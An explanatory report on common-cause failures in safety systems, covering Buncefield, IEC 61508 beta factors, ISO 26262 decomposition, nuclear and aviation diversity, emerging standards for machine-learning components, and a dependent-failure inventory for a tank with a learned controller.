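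A shared level gauge contributed to the accident at the Buncefield depot in England on 11 December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the control room saw a constant level and the alarms that depended on the same gauge stayed silent. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

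### A learned early-warning layer

A learned model can also monitor a plant without controlling it. A model trained on years of temperature, flow and vibration records may detect a sticking valve hours before a tank overfills. The controller, alarm and trip stay as they were, so if the model misses the fault, the tank is as well protected as before, unless people have changed how they run the plant.

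Suppose the warnings let operators prevent half of all upsets. If the warnings and the alarm failed independently, adding the warnings would halve the accident rate. But both depend on the same operator. Suppose nobody is at the desk in 5% of cases, and this accounts for half of the alarm's 10% failure rate. The warning and the alarm then both fail in about 7.4% of cases, compared with 5% if they were independent, and the accident rate falls by only about a quarter.

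The owner may also be tempted to use the gain to justify testing the trip less often. A hidden fault in the trip lasts until the next test, so doubling the interval between tests roughly doubles the trip's pfd, from 0.01 to 0.02. This cancels even the full benefit of halving the upset rate. If the model later stops working unnoticed, perhaps because the tank now holds a different fuel, the accident rate rises to 0.0002, twice the original figure.

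Narrower operating margins have a similar effect. If the level rises by 1% of the tank's height each minute, moving the alarm from 90% to 95% cuts the operator's time to respond from ten minutes to five. A cautious owner would leave the learned model out of the calculation and keep the old margins and test intervals, much as the British nuclear sandbox advised designers to assume that the AI component fails.

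### Scoring common-cause defences

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which the process and car industries derived their own. It includes a method for estimating β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels in the beta-factor model. Engineers work through a checklist covering such matters as cable separation, differences in technology, maintenance procedures, staff training and environmental testing. Each defence earns points, and a table converts the total into β:

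| Score | β for logic units | β for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the tank has two trips, each with a pfd of 0.01, and their sensors score 60. Their β is 5%, and the joint pfd is about 0.0006. If separate cable routes and separate maintenance raise the score to 75, β falls to 2% and the joint pfd to about 0.0003. The points reflect expert judgement, but the method gives owners a reason to fix particular weaknesses, and no score gives a β of zero.

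The method covers only hardware failures. Two neural networks can run in separate rooms on separate power supplies and still misread the same picture. For software, IEC 61508 requires an analysis of common causes and defences against the credible ones. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) quotes the standard's warning that no algorithm for combining the recommended techniques will be correct for every application.

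Showing independence can also reduce development costs. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a higher level requires stricter development. If one system runs software at different levels, developers must build all of it to the highest level unless they can show independence. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites an expert estimate that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the development cost. Developers therefore have a financial reason to claim independence.

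One software tool assigns a program and its checker to processor cores. If both run on the same core, a hardware fault can disable both, so the checker protects only against design faults. The tool also generates a safety argument for the chosen layout, in which automatic checks support 49% to 62% of the lowest-level claims. The rest need evidence from outside the tool. In particular, the tool cannot show that two programs don't share a design mistake.

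### Splitting an integrity level in a car

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, has its own scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, the strictest. Parts with no safety requirement need only ordinary quality management (QM). Developers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts if each part can meet the requirement by itself. They can develop the parts to levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM. These combinations are conventions about how carefully to develop each part. They don't establish that two level B programs fail together as rarely as one level D program fails.

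Before making the split, developers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They list everything that might make both parts fail, including shared power, clocks and inputs, identical components, common development tools, and heat or vibration that reaches both. For each plausible cause, they must either show that it cannot make both parts fail or add a measure to prevent that.

The analysis also covers cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes the other's. If engineers rule these out, the parts have what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference, which is weaker than independence. For example, memory protection can stop a neural network from overwriting the emergency braking program's data, but low sun can still blind both if they use the same camera.

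*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies this approach to a learned component with a safety monitor. Engineers examine how each part could fail and remove the causes that could affect both. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop the monitor to the full original level, which is the split between D and QM. But the monitor must then meet the whole safety requirement alone. A LiDAR check can do this for a large stationary obstacle, but there may be no conventional program that can predict when a pedestrian will step into the road.

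Splitting the requirement into two level B parts would require the developer to show that the network itself meets level B. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that this is hard with existing processes because nobody can review the network's internal logic line by line, so the developer has to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

They also propose using three or more networks with different inputs, or with different designs, training data and development teams. They suggest treating the networks' wrong outputs like hardware faults that are dangerous only when three or more occur independently, for which ISO 26262 requires no further measures. The proposal depends on the networks failing independently, but measured correlations between the failures of learned models give good reason to doubt that they would.

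### Assuming that shared software fails

In the NRC's diversity and defence-in-depth analysis, analysts divide a nuclear plant's digital systems into blocks and assume that all blocks with the same software fail together when the plant needs them, so they don't have to estimate a correlation between failures. They then calculate the consequences of each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a burst pipe. If radiation releases would exceed the limits, the plant needs another means of protection that the shared failure would not disable. This could be a hard-wired trip, or an operator with enough time and information to act.

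The result depends on which blocks the analysts consider alike. A method published for the NRC in 1994 lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. It has no separate entry for training data. Two networks with different code and the same training images could therefore look like diverse software, although they would probably share many mistakes.

In guidance that Ashmore and colleagues quote, the NRC also warns against relying too much on different software versions written from the same requirements.

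### Dissimilar computers in aircraft

Aviation guidance also uses dissimilarity but gives it little numerical credit. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, treats dissimilar programs as a supplement to careful development because developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar the programs are. ARP 4761 provides techniques for finding parts that could fail together. By contrast, a US military handbook calls for a common-mode failure probability of one in a billion for some flight functions, supported by fault trees and hazard analysis.

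The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer built around different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel with separate software, making four programs in all. Ashmore and colleagues describe an incident in which the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type overheated because some of their components did not meet the required temperature range. The computers of the other type took over. The incident is good evidence that dissimilar hardware can survive a shared cause of failure, but it does not show that the programs would have avoided the same design mistake.

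Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers. Separate teams wrote the lanes' software in the same programming language. On an earlier Boeing project that led to this design, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that the 777's dissimilarity comes mostly from the processors and compilers, and that engineers cannot rely on diverse design to prevent common-mode software failures.

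A long service record is not enough to show that channels are independent either. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew braked manually, stopping about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another observed failure of this type. By the 3/p rule, a clean record of that length would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 2.9 million flight cycles.

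Aircraft designers can also develop one part to a less strict standard if another protects against its failure. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how this could work for neural networks. Aviation assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. Designers could develop a network to level C if a simple monitor developed to level A checks it, but this protects mainly against wrong outputs. If the monitor disconnects the network, the aircraft loses the function the network performed.

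A backup can restore the function if the primary system fails. Conventional designs may combine a level A primary system with a level C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. With a learned primary system, Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels so that the conventional backup is at level A. But in the simplest backup design, the primary system has to detect its own failure and hand over. Fenn and colleagues find little evidence that a learned perception system can do this reliably, so a designer would probably need a separate monitor.

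### Rules and drafts for learned components

Several standards bodies are extending these tests to learned components, but much of the work is still in draft. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. According to ISO (2024), it applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production road vehicles other than mopeds, and its framework covers data quality, architectural measures against failures and the evidence for a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and a catalogue entry dated 10 February 2026 lists it as due for revision.

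The cross-industry work began with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that provides information but sets no requirements. The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the development of safety functions (ISO/IEC, 2024). The second use is the Simplex arrangement.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have three parts. ISO/IEC describes the first as requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says in its *New Work Item Proposal* that the second gives guidance on all three uses and considers how security threats affect safety. The third contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The draft must still pass at least one more approval stage before publication.

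SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are jointly writing aviation's main draft standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are targeted for June 2027.

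AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA also published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but had not responded to the comments by September. The proposal covers AI systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the first one's general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, which is guidance rather than a rule, to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

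In nuclear power, the NRC assessed in 2024 where its existing guidance does not fit AI, though the assessment sets no binding requirements. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this assessment the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety and identifies several problems with learned models, including rare inputs, inputs unlike the training data and the lack of a reliable reference answer for testing.

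Grosvenor and colleagues argue that nuclear, aviation and space guidance is converging on one arrangement, in which a learned model proposes an action, an independently designed check can reject it, and a validated reference, usually a physics model, determines the outcome. They work for a company that builds such a system, and they acknowledge that the guidance documents do not form a single certification regime. They are right to argue against relying on a model to check its own output, because its confidence score has the same blind spots. But a physics model is a weaker check on a learned model that was trained on the physics model's output.

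The 2025 National Academies report extends independence to testing by recommending that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own test data, so that it does not repeat the developers' omissions. It also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. This would probably catch individual oversights, but teams with similar training may all miss the same hazard, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The report also finds that some assumptions cannot be checked before a system enters service, such as whether the test data represent future unfamiliar inputs.

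### An inventory of shared causes

A dependent failure analysis of the fuel tank, with a neural network as its controller and a conventional high-level trip, might produce the following list:

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | A low reading makes the network keep filling and the trip stay open | Drawings and a site inspection show separate transmitters; the trip still works when engineers feed the network a false reading |
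| Connection to the tank | Dirt blocks the opening that both transmitters use | An inspection finds separate openings |
| Fuel density | Both calculate level from pressure and assume 800 kg per cubic metre; with fuel at 720, both read 9 metres when the level is 10 | The trip uses a float switch, and tests with the lightest fuel confirm its setting |
| Inlet valve | The only valve sticks open | The trip has its own valve, and regular tests show that it closes fully |
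| Power or compressed air | A supply failure stops both | Engineers cut each supply in a test, and the trip's valve closes |
| Computer network | A faulty update or an attacker changes both | The trip has no connection through which anyone can change its settings remotely |
| Calibration | A technician sets both transmitters with the same faulty instrument | Records show different reference instruments, and a comparison with the measured level confirms both readings |
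| Maintenance | Staff disable the trip while the network keeps filling the tank | An interlock prevents filling whenever the trip is disabled, and staff test the interlock |
| Training data | The records include fillings that the trip ended, so the network learned to rely on it | In simulation without the trip, each new version stops at the right level, including in faults missing from the records |
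| Hazard study | Nobody considered a second pump that fills the tank faster than the trip can close | A separate team repeats the study without seeing the first, and a test at the highest possible flow confirms the closing time |

An engineer can check most of the physical causes by inspection and testing within a few days. The evidence in the last two rows is weaker, because a simulation or a second study may miss a hazard that the first study also missed. If one shared cause makes the network overfill the tank and also disables the alarm and the trip, the accident rate rises by the full frequency of that cause. A cause that occurs once in 10,000 years would double the original estimate of 0.0001 accidents a year.
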